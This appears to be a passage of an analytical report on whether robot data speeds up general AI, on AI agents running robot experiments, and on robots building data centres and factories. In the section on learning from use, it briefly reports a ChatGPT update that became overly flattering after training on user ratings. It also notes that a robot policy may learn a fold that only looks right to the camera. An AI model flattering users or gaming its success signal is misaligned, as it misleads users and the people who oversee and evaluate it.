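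θ_merged = θ_original + Σ α_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Each term σ_k u_k v_kᵀ is one direction in which robot training changed the model, and α_k lies between 0 and 1. Setting every α_k to 0 gives the original model, and setting every α_k to 1 gives the robot policy. The merged version of π0.5 shows that one network can both answer questions about photos and control simulated robots. Its score on the photo questions recovered to 48.7%, and its average success on three sets of simulated robot tasks was 90%, compared with 91% for π0.5 itself.

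The merged model still scored below PaliGemma on questions about robot scenes, at 32% against 44% on the state of objects and 17% against 22% on spatial relations. This is weak evidence against a benefit from robot data, because Aissi and colleagues tuned the merger to reproduce PaliGemma's captions, which left little room to surpass it. But it does show that keeping old skills is different from gaining new ones, and most research on forgetting aims only to keep old skills.

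### Questions made from robot recordings

Robot recordings have helped general models more when researchers turned them into questions and answers. For *RoboInter*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people and software label 230,000 recordings, then converted the labels into about 2.2 million questions. The questions cover where an object should go, which way the gripper moved, whether a step succeeded and what should come next.

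Training on them greatly improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's performance on physical tests. Its score for pointing to a suitable free space rose from 18.9% to 65.8%, and its score for planning robot tasks rose from 38.4 to 74.4. Its general skills changed much less, and mostly for the worse. Its score for reading text in photos fell from 84.9 to 83.0, and its score on a broad test of visual skills (MM-Vet) fell from 67.1% to 62.3%. Its POPE score rose from 85.9% to 91.4%, so the training may have helped it recognise objects.

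Part of the improvement probably comes from learning how to answer. Li and colleagues measured the original Qwen model at 18.9% on the free-space test, while *Mind to Hand* reports 10.9% for the same model and test. If differences in prompts and scoring can nearly double a score, training may also raise it by teaching the model to give coordinates in the expected form.

*Mind to Hand* also separates the effect of training on questions from the effect of training on movements better than most studies. Astribot first trained a Qwen model on questions about images, which covered planning, space, paths and general topics. It then trained the model on movements from several kinds of robot, mixed with a smaller share of questions.

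| Test | Original model | After questions | After adding robot movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning about scenes (SAT) | 62.7 | 74.7 | 69.3 |
| Basic 2D and 3D vision (CV-Bench) | 79.1 | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Spatial relations in robot scenes (EmbSpatial) | 71.3 | 75.6 | 71.7 |
| Pointing to free space (Where2Place) | 10.9 | 69.1 | 64.1 |
| Locating objects and places from descriptions (RefSpatial) | 7.0 | 51.0 | 50.8 |
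| Spatial questions for robots (RoboSpatial) | 46.5 | 62.6 | 56.6 |
| Depth and spatial relations (BLINK) | 81.7 | 82.4 | 80.9 |

The questions improved all seven scores, and adding movements lowered all seven by 0.3 to 6 points. Astribot reasonably emphasises that the model kept most of its gains, and the cut in question data may explain the decline better than the movements do. Even so, adding movements didn't improve the model's understanding of space, though this is the kind of experiment in which it should have.

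*RoboReason* (Anupam, Lal and colleagues, 2026) uses sorting puzzles in which a model must put shuffled frames from a robot recording in order, or rank objects by distance or from left to right. GPT-5, a 2025 model, put five frames in the right order less than 20% of the time, compared with under 1% for random guessing. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 8,900 puzzles of each kind raised its scores on several robotics and visual reasoning tests, but no training method raised all of them, and some scores fell.

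When Anupam and colleagues trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, the models improved a lot on the spatial puzzles but only a little on the frame-ordering puzzles, which are the closest of these tasks to understanding how actions cause results. For the distance puzzles, a separate vision program estimated the correct answers from single images, so the robot supplied only the photographs.

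Ordinary images might improve a model's spatial judgement as well as robot data does. *MultihopSpatial* (2026) trained a Qwen model only on questions that require several steps of spatial reasoning, such as finding one object relative to another. The model's scores rose on five other spatial tests. Models can therefore improve their spatial judgement without physical interaction, using cheaper data.

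Google has the most prominent family of models specialised in physical reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* reports that the model of that name averaged 62.8 on 15 tests of physical reasoning, compared with 60.6 for GPT-5 and 59.3 for the general Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the specialised model's performance on science, coding and college-level image questions as comparable to that of similar models. Specialisation thus raised physical reasoning scores by a few points without a large loss elsewhere, but it brought no clear general gain.

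Google DeepMind (2026) reported in April that Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 beat the general Gemini 3.0 Flash on four robotics tasks. Version 2 followed in July, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* lists its strengths as judging whether a task succeeded, answering questions about physical scenes and reading instruments. These comparisons don't measure how much of the advantage comes from robot data rather than labelled images or better training.

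### Video models and physics

Video-prediction models should benefit from robot data sooner than text models, because robots produce video of objects reacting to deliberate actions. Chi and colleagues argue that "authentic physical intuition" requires large amounts of real interaction, and that models trained on internet video learn what the world looks like better than how it works. Their 14-billion-parameter WoW model scored 80.16% for obeying physical laws on their own 606-sample benchmark.

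WoW presents its benchmark score as systematic evidence for the role of interaction, which is too strong. The benchmark consists of robot recordings, so a model trained on 2 million robot recordings benefits from familiarity with such footage as well as from what it has learned about physics. WoW also predicts video from a starting image and a written instruction, while a separate network infers the robot's movements. A high score therefore suggests that training on video of robots touching things helps a model predict more such video, but it is weak evidence on whether the motor commands matter.

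Meta's V-JEPA 2 needed little robot data to plan simple robot movements in unfamiliar laboratories. Meta first trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video, then used about 62 hours of robot recordings to teach an added module how movements change the scene. Meta kept the original video network fixed during this second stage, so the robot data enabled the system to act but did not change its general understanding of video.

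A fair test would be to train two copies of a video model on the same robot recordings, including the robot's commands for only one of them. Both copies would then predict scenes with no robot in them, such as a child stacking blocks. If the copy trained with commands made fewer physical mistakes, the commands would have improved the model's understanding of physics.

### Help in the other direction

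There is much more evidence that general knowledge helps robots. VLM2VLA was asked to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent from its robot data. It succeeded 60% of the time, twice as often as the version that coded movements as rare symbols. Yu and colleagues gave a policy access to an unchanged copy of the original model, which raised its average success rate on four simulated tasks from 52.5% to 58.4%. When Li and colleagues started a policy from their question-trained model, its success rate on a real robot in unfamiliar conditions rose from 38.3% to 58.3%.

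When Google directed a robot through long tasks with its physical-reasoning model instead of a general Gemini model, failures fell from 44.5% to 22%, mainly because the plans were better.

Adding other kinds of data to robot data does not always improve a robot's performance. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), web data helped π0.5 mainly with objects missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. *UniWAM* found nearly the same success rate with robot data alone (67.5%) as when questions about images were added (67.1%). *Vlaser* (2025) warns that higher scores on tests of physical reasoning may not lead to better control of a robot.

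Even transfer from one robot task to another is unreliable. *StarVLA-α* (2026) compared several kinds of extra robot pretraining for a general vision-language model. The extra data helped when it closely matched the target task, but data from other settings could make results worse. If robot data often fails to help with other robot tasks, large benefits for tasks that don't involve robots would be surprising.

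### Learning from use in chatbots and coding agents

Chatbots and coding tools have had millions of users for years, so they are a guide to what a flywheel can add to a general model. Levine thought that an automatic version of the slow, human-run flywheel was close, but that drawing reliable lessons from use was technically difficult.

Customers' requests have been valuable from the start. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI took most of its prompts from people using its earlier models. OpenAI could see from these what people wanted, but it paid workers to write and rank the answers. Evaluators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

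Automatic signals work well on narrow tasks. In September 2025 the company behind the coding tool Cursor reported that it had retrained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. The tool was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

Broader signals, such as user ratings, can reward the wrong behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that made the model too flattering. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the safeguards against flattery.

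Data from users has mostly made models better at giving people what they want, but the best-documented leaps in reasoning came from other sources. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a competition mathematics exam by practising on problems with checkable answers, without data from users. A data flywheel can therefore greatly improve a product without being the main source of new general ability.

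A robot's mistakes are usually easier to see than a chatbot's. Flattering the user won't hide a badly folded shirt, though a policy may still learn to make a fold that only looks right to the camera. As Levine pointed out, people working beside a robot also want the job done, so they have a reason to correct the robot.

Robots are at a disadvantage compared with coding agents because software can often be tested automatically in seconds, and a failed attempt takes no effort to reset. AgiBot's 96 phone-packing robots needed people to label and reset every attempt. The coding tool Cursor also handled about 40,000 times as many requests in a day as those robots made attempts.

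Models that judge success could replace the people who label attempts, but they would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose a robot succeeds in 990 of 1,000 attempts, and the model mislabels 4% of the attempts. It would label about 40 successes and 10 real failures as failures, so about four-fifths of the "failures" in the training data would actually be successes. Models are also often too slow to judge success while a robot is moving, according to *Gemini Robotics 1.5*.

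Even a perfect signal of success at a task such as folding would mainly make robots better at that task. Coding data is different because much AI research produces software, so improvements in coding directly help researchers develop new models.

### Where robot data could make a difference

Robot data could plausibly speed up progress in related skills such as judging distance and free space, following a physical task, recognising whether it succeeded and predicting what happens when objects touch. These skills are also useful outside robotics. An assistant in smart glasses could guide someone through a repair, and a camera on an assembly line could spot a missed step. Video models could also become better simulators for engineers.

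Most of these gains could arrive before robots are common, because they depend on labelled recordings rather than a large working fleet. Recordings of people may supply much of the data. Deployed robots would add what those recordings lack, which is failures and the results of varied actions. These additions should matter most for predicting physical contact.

The evidence does not extend to mathematics, software, scientific reasoning from text or general language ability. In the experiments on forgetting, training models to control robots usually left these skills unchanged or made them worse. Most of those experiments used models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, trained on demonstrations. Human video became useful to robot policies only once the policies' training was varied enough, and a similar threshold could exist for general reasoning. A far larger model, trained on millions of hours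 of robots' own attempts, might show effects that today's experiments can't detect.

A developer could look for such effects by training three copies of a general model with the same computing power. The first would get robot recordings along with the commands sent to the robots, the second would get the same recordings without the commands, and the third would get an equal amount of ordinary text and video. If the first copy did best on physics questions, that would support the case for learning by acting. It would also have to do best in mathematics or software to suggest that robot data could noticeably change the pace of AI research.

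## How AI progress speeds up robots, and how robots could speed up AI

So far, general AI models have helped robots much more than robots have helped AI. Robot developers use these models as the starting point for policies and also use them to label training data, write code and, since 2026, run experiments on real robots. Robots could speed up AI by building the data centres, chip plants and power supplies it needs, but only once large numbers of them can do this work.

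### Ready-made models and automatic labels

Xiaomi started from another company's model to build most of its robot policy. In the 5-billion-parameter version described in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, 4.4 billion parameters come from Alibaba's openly available Qwen3-VL, and the other 0.6 billion generate movements. When Alibaba releases a better model, Xiaomi can build its next policy on it without paying for the original training.

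Xiaomi's software cut the recordings into clips of equal length, and another Alibaba model labelled each clip with a description of how the grippers and objects had moved. Labelling 100,000 hours of footage in two weeks works out to about 300 hours of footage per hour. A person labelling at playback speed for 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years. But people still divided the robot recordings used in the later training stage into meaningful steps.

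### AI agents that run robot experiments

Language models can also control a robot by writing programs for it. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models this way in March and found that they succeeded less often when researchers removed high-level commands that people had written. By September, *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reported that general-purpose agents such as Codex and Claude Code succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight real-robot set-ups. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't measure progress over those six months.

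The agents in the September study saved what they learned in written documents. Reading these documents made later attempts more efficient, and a weaker model succeeded more often when it was given them. The documents would also be easier to delete if a customer withdrew its data.

An agent that chooses every movement is slow and expensive. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) instead uses an agent only during development, when it can ask for a human demonstration, try an idea in simulation or test it on the robot. The finished program then runs without the agent.

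Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, let coding agents do the research itself. Each of eight stations had a two-armed robot, a computer and its own agent. People first helped the agents write two programs for each task, one to put the objects back and one to judge success, for which people supplied a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. To check a zip tie, for example, an agent wrote a program that compares two camera views and returns a result within 150 milliseconds. The agents then worked without people, reading research papers, choosing learning methods, changing the training code, testing the results on the robots and copying good ideas from each other.

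This removes two jobs, labelling and resetting, that people had to do for AgiBot's 96 phone-packing robots. For difficult tasks, though, the reset program returns the robot to the start of the hardest phase, such as holding a pin above its hole, so the robot gets most of its practice on that phase.

Going from one robot to eight cut the time needed to learn to push a T-shaped block into place from about five hours to two, and the time needed to learn to insert pins into 4 mm holes from more than 90 minutes to about 40. The eight robots learned more than twice as fast as one, but used about three times as much robot time in total. The agents in larger teams spent more time reading each other's work, and the cost of running them grew faster than the number of robots.

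The headline success rate of 99% should also be read with care, because it allows the robot eight retries. If the attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 40% of them would reach 99%. All three agents that Xiao and colleagues tested solved the block task in a simulator, but two failed on the real robot.

These comparisons are mainly between fleets of different sizes, so they don't show how much faster the agents are than human engineers. But Xiao and colleagues report that the agents reached 100% on pin insertion faster than a leading method that relies on human help. The agents' notes on pin insertion then helped with seating a graphics processor in a motherboard, which is a small part of assembling AI servers.

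### What faster software research cannot shorten

The benefit of faster research depends on how much of a project consists of work that AI can speed up. If AI makes a share f of the work k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose a robot team spends half its year on coding and analysis and the other half on physical trials. If coding and analysis became ten times as fast, the year's work would take 6.6 months, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even if they took no time at all, the team would only work twice as fast.

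More robots can shorten some trials. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts requires 3,000 attempts without a failure. At three minutes each, those take 150 robot-hours, so 96 robots could finish them in under two hours if they needed no resets. Wear takes longer to test. A rig that closed a robot hand every two seconds without stopping would need about six weeks to reach 1.75 million grasps, the number a hand would make in a busy year at a factory, and the extra heat might cause failures that normal use would not.

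Factories take longer still. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) puts the time to build a new one at 6 to 9 months in China if money is no object and usually two years or more in the West, though converting an American car plant can take 6 to 10 months. AI can also draft the safety documents for certification faster, but the international standard for robots that balance on their legs is not due until about 2028.

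### General AI laboratories enter robotics

Google DeepMind is widely seen as the leader among the general AI laboratories that work on robots. It released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the model the company's most capable vision-language-action model. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that Google tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates were 30 to 100% higher than the earlier baseline, depending on the task, and the robots worked 20 to 30% faster. If these gains are relative, a rise from 40% to 80% would count as a 100% gain, so the figures don't show whether the robots are reliable enough for paid work.

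Google also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, while a second Google model tracked the overall job. Google didn't disclose the number of attempts or the pace. If the 96% applies to each bracket, a robot that moved 72 an hour, as Figure's humanoids did at BMW, would make about three mistakes an hour.

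Chinese laboratories are at an earlier stage. According to InternetUA's *Китайські компанії DeepSeek і Moonshot розробляють фізичний ШІ для роботів* (2026), the Financial Times reported on 4 December that DeepSeek and Moonshot were recruiting researchers for robot models. DeepSeek advertised for people to give its models "eyes and a body". Moonshot and its rival Z.ai already have small teams. In the US, OpenAI is hiring engineers to make robot parts. Global Times' *Giving AI models bodies* (2026) adds that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, wants a model that breaks a user's goal into steps and adjusts the plan as the robot works. Some Moonshot researchers have moved to robotics part-time.

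These companies have strong models and a lot of computing power but little robot data. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Global Times that firms used to collecting cheap text from the internet have yet to adapt to the slow and costly work of recording robots. Partnerships are one way to address this. DeepSeek bought shares worth about $21 million when the robot maker Unitree went public in August, and 凤凰网 reports that the two agreed to work together on models for humanoids.

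General models may already be helping robots without robot-specific training. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, said in October that GPT-6 had brought breakthroughs in task planning and navigation. His claim fits Playground's ranking, which general language models lead. The laboratories' hiring therefore follows real progress in robot control, although job advertisements alone don't show that their own robot models will be good.

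### Who will build the data centres?

Patel asked whether enough people would be available by 2030 to do the building that growing AI investment would require. He cited projections of 100 to 300 gigawatts of AI computing capacity, and calculated that even 100 to 200 gigawatts would mean an extra $2–4 trillion of capital spending a year on data centres, chip plants and solar panel factories. If a shortage of builders is the main limit, capable robots would directly speed up AI.

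Levine replied that robots could be 100 feet tall or tiny, and that they could build data centres in remote places where few workers would want to live. He also pointed out that making robots is itself physical work, so better robots should make it easier to produce more of them.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects much less growth than Patel assumed. Its World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projects that all data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That is an average of 114 gigawatts, about double the 2025 level. AI accounts for about three-quarters of the increase, or about 44 gigawatts. Capacity is higher than average use, but Patel's range still looks high.

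Even Patel's range may not need an enormous workforce. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, planned for about 1.2 gigawatts, had roughly 6,000 construction workers in 2025, or 5,000 per gigawatt. If companies built 40 gigawatts a year and each site took 18 months, 60 gigawatts would be under construction at any time, employing about 300,000 people. That is less than 4% of American construction workers. But this estimate leaves out power stations and chip plants, and some trades would be in much shorter supply than others. If a third of the 300,000 were electricians, the sites would employ about one in eight American electricians.

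The IEA named four limits on data-centre growth: grid connections, chip packaging, memory and power equipment. It did not list a shortage of builders, though each of the four involves some manual work.

Connecting a power plant to the grid involves a lot of waiting. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American plant completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years to go from requesting a connection to operating, compared with less than two years in 2008. Building a solar farm usually takes only a year or two of that time. Robots could help build lines and substations, but they can't do much about queues, engineering studies or land disputes.

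Chip packaging joins processors and memory into a single unit. Like memory production, it happens in clean rooms where machines already do most of the handling, so more general-purpose robots inside these plants would add little output. But labor shortages can delay the construction of new plants. In 2023, the chipmaker TSMC delayed its first Arizona factory by about a year, partly because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install equipment. This supports Patel's concern, but carefully installing expensive machines is much harder for a robot than carrying boxes.

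Making power equipment offers the best opening for robots in factories. Workers still wind and insulate the coils of many large transformers by hand. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put average transformer lead times at about 120 weeks in 2024, up from around 50 in 2021. A robot that could wind coils might shorten the wait, if manufacturers could also get enough of the special steel used in the cores. But the robot would have to handle heavy, flexible material precisely, and a bad coil can ruin a transformer worth millions of dollars.

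Robots could therefore ease some of the bottlenecks by 2030, mainly by helping to make power equipment and build plants. Queues and permits would still cause delays, and the machines that make chips would still be scarce.

### Robots on building sites and in laboratories

The robots furthest along in energy construction are specialised machines. In 2023, Built Robotics introduced a vehicle that drives up to 300 steel piles a day for solar farms with a crew of two. In 2024, the power company AES introduced Maximo, a robot that lifts solar panels into place. AES said Maximo halved the time and cost of installation. The robot had installed nearly 10 megawatts by then. One gigawatt takes about two million 500-watt panels, so Maximo would have to work at a far larger scale to affect AI's power supply.

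The earthmoving start-up TerraFirma raised $290 million at a valuation of $2.9 billion to fit existing construction machines with robotic controls, according to a Forbes report listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. It hires champion video gamers to operate the machines remotely. This could save labour if one operator can switch between several sites, but much less than an autonomous machine would.

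Laboratory robots have a longer record. In 2020, Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot had run 688 chemistry experiments in eight days and found a catalyst six times as active as the one it started with. In 2023, researchers reported that Berkeley's A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, though other chemists disputed whether the materials were new. These robots can quickly search a well-defined set of options. Their effect on AI is indirect, because most AI experiments run on computers. A robot might find a better material for chips or batteries, but a factory would need years to adopt it.

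### Could robots build robots?

Forecasts of a rapid robot build-out often use doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at a steady rate of growth. If it grows from N₀ to N₁ over a period t, the doubling time is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N₁/N₀)

Counterpoint's figures imply that humanoid output will grow from 16,000 in 2025 to about 54,000 in 2026, doubling every 6.8 months. Denain and Rivière found a similar doubling time of six months for 2022 to 2025, but they warn that this growth started from a tiny base. Official Chinese figures suggest even higher output, with more than 40,000 humanoids built in the first half of 2026.

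In one of the boldest estimates, Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* suggests that the world could make a billion robots a year within about five years if they became good enough to replace people in many physical jobs. Todd starts from the total weight of cars produced, which is about 90 million a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. If half of that capacity could go into 80 kg robots, the factories could make about 840 million a year. He assumes that cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production, so a thousandfold increase would cut the price from $100,000 to about $10,000. He calculates that without the car factories, growing from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years at one doubling a year.

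Weight is a poor measure of what a factory can make, because a car's mass is largely pressed steel, while a humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, or gearboxes. Denain and Rivière estimate that current production of these parts could supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. Todd's billion would need 2,000 times as much. One reader told him that suppliers and calibration would be the real constraints, and that moving from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. In the LessWrong discussion *How quickly could robots scale up*, another reader guessed that it would take only about a year after the arrival of AI far more capable than people. These readers disagree mostly about what such an AI could do, which can't be determined from factory data.

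Denain and Rivière's own estimate is lower but still very large. They imagine that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027 because robots can suddenly do most manual work. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million a year is plausible. Their estimate leaves out any help from the robots themselves.

That help may matter little in final assembly, which needs few workers. Agility plans for 500 workers to build 10,000 robots a year, or about 100 hours of labour per robot. At that rate, assembling all 54,000 humanoids of 2026 would take 2,700 people. A robot that works 4,000 hours a year at 80% of human speed, and needs a person in control for 10% of that time, supplies 2,880 hours of human-equivalent labour a year. About 1,900 such robots could do all the assembly, but they wouldn't increase the supply of parts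 such as reducers. Robots would have to make parts and build factories to have much effect on growth.

Suppose human-run factories double output every 12 months from the 2026 base of 54,000, and robots can do the work that takes up 40% of that time twice as fast. The doubling time then falls to 12 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 9.6 months.

| Robots' help with building | Doubling time | Humanoids made in 2030 |
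|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 860,000 |
| From the start of 2029 | 12 months, then 9.6 | 1.2 million |
| From the start of 2027 | 9.6 months | 1.7 million |
| From the start of 2027, with robots' share of the work instant | 7.2 months | 5.5 million |

The assumptions are invented, but they show why timing matters. The robots of late 2026 can't do as much as 40% of this work, so the scenarios in the third and fourth rows aren't possible with them. Help that starts in 2029 adds about 40% to output in 2030, which is less than the difference between many published forecasts. Over another ten years, though, doubling every 9.6 months instead of every 12 would produce more than five times as much output.

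### The industrial explosion

Some researchers expect this feedback to transform the whole economy. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that this would happen in three stages. First, AI directs human workers and makes them much more productive. Then robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. In the last stage, much smaller and faster machines take over production. Growth speeds up at each stage because people, who take two decades to grow up and train, no longer limit how much work gets done.

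Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast physical output could grow in the second stage. He uses 2017 US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and the buildings and machines each one needs. He then replaces human labour with robots and computer chips and assumes that all output is reinvested. Output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. If half the output went to consumers, output would double every 20 months.

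The main reason for the speed is reinvestment. People consume about four-fifths of what today's economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building more factories would be of little use without workers to staff them. Once factories can make robots to do that work, adding new machines remains worthwhile for much longer.

Binder assumes AI that can do any cognitive job as well as a person, and he says current systems are not close to this. His yearly doubling also describes an economy that robots already run. From today's economy, he expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, with robot output reaching tens of millions within a few years. His argument therefore allows for a modest effect by 2030, even if it is right about later years.

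He also makes early robots look more profitable than they are. In his example, a $30,000 robot replaces $30-an-hour labor around the clock and pays for itself in six weeks. This assumes that the robot works at full human speed and needs no upkeep or supervision. By its maker's figures, Agility's Digit takes about 1.4 years to pay for itself, even with 120-hour weeks and no supervision costs.

One objection is that robots won't be able to do everything. Binder answers that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, because the people robots replace can move to the remaining tasks. In general, the limit is 1/(1 − a), where a is the share of work that robots can do. At 95% the limit is 20-fold, but at 50% it is only twofold, and at 10% production can grow by only 11%. The formula also assumes that displaced workers can retrain quickly,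 for example from packer to electrician. The objection is therefore strong while robots can do only a small share of jobs, and it weakens as they improve.

Binder doesn't expect materials to stop growth, because mining makes up only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy by much. Oil is the exception, since cheap reserves would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. This argument is reasonable over decades, but in the short run a shortage of one part can delay a whole robot, and a new mine often takes more than ten years to open.

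Energy slows growth more. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the economy's doubling time to nearly two years. Robots would use little power at first. A million working robots, at Todd's figure of 0.3 kilowatts each, would draw 0.3 gigawatts, less than one large data centre. A billion would draw 300 gigawatts, the top of Patel's range for AI.

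On permits, Binder argues that a state or country that bans robots would lose the work to a neighbour, so some government would eventually allow them. This competition probably makes a permanent worldwide halt unlikely, but it doesn't make approvals quick. According to the IEA, planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, even though their developers have plenty of money and strong reasons to hurry.

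The last objection is that people may not want so many goods. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a large need, but early robot makers depend on customers who can pay and who save money by using robots. Todd accepts that demand would be lower if robots performed poorly at first. For example, a company that needs one supervisor for every two robots has little reason to order a thousand more.
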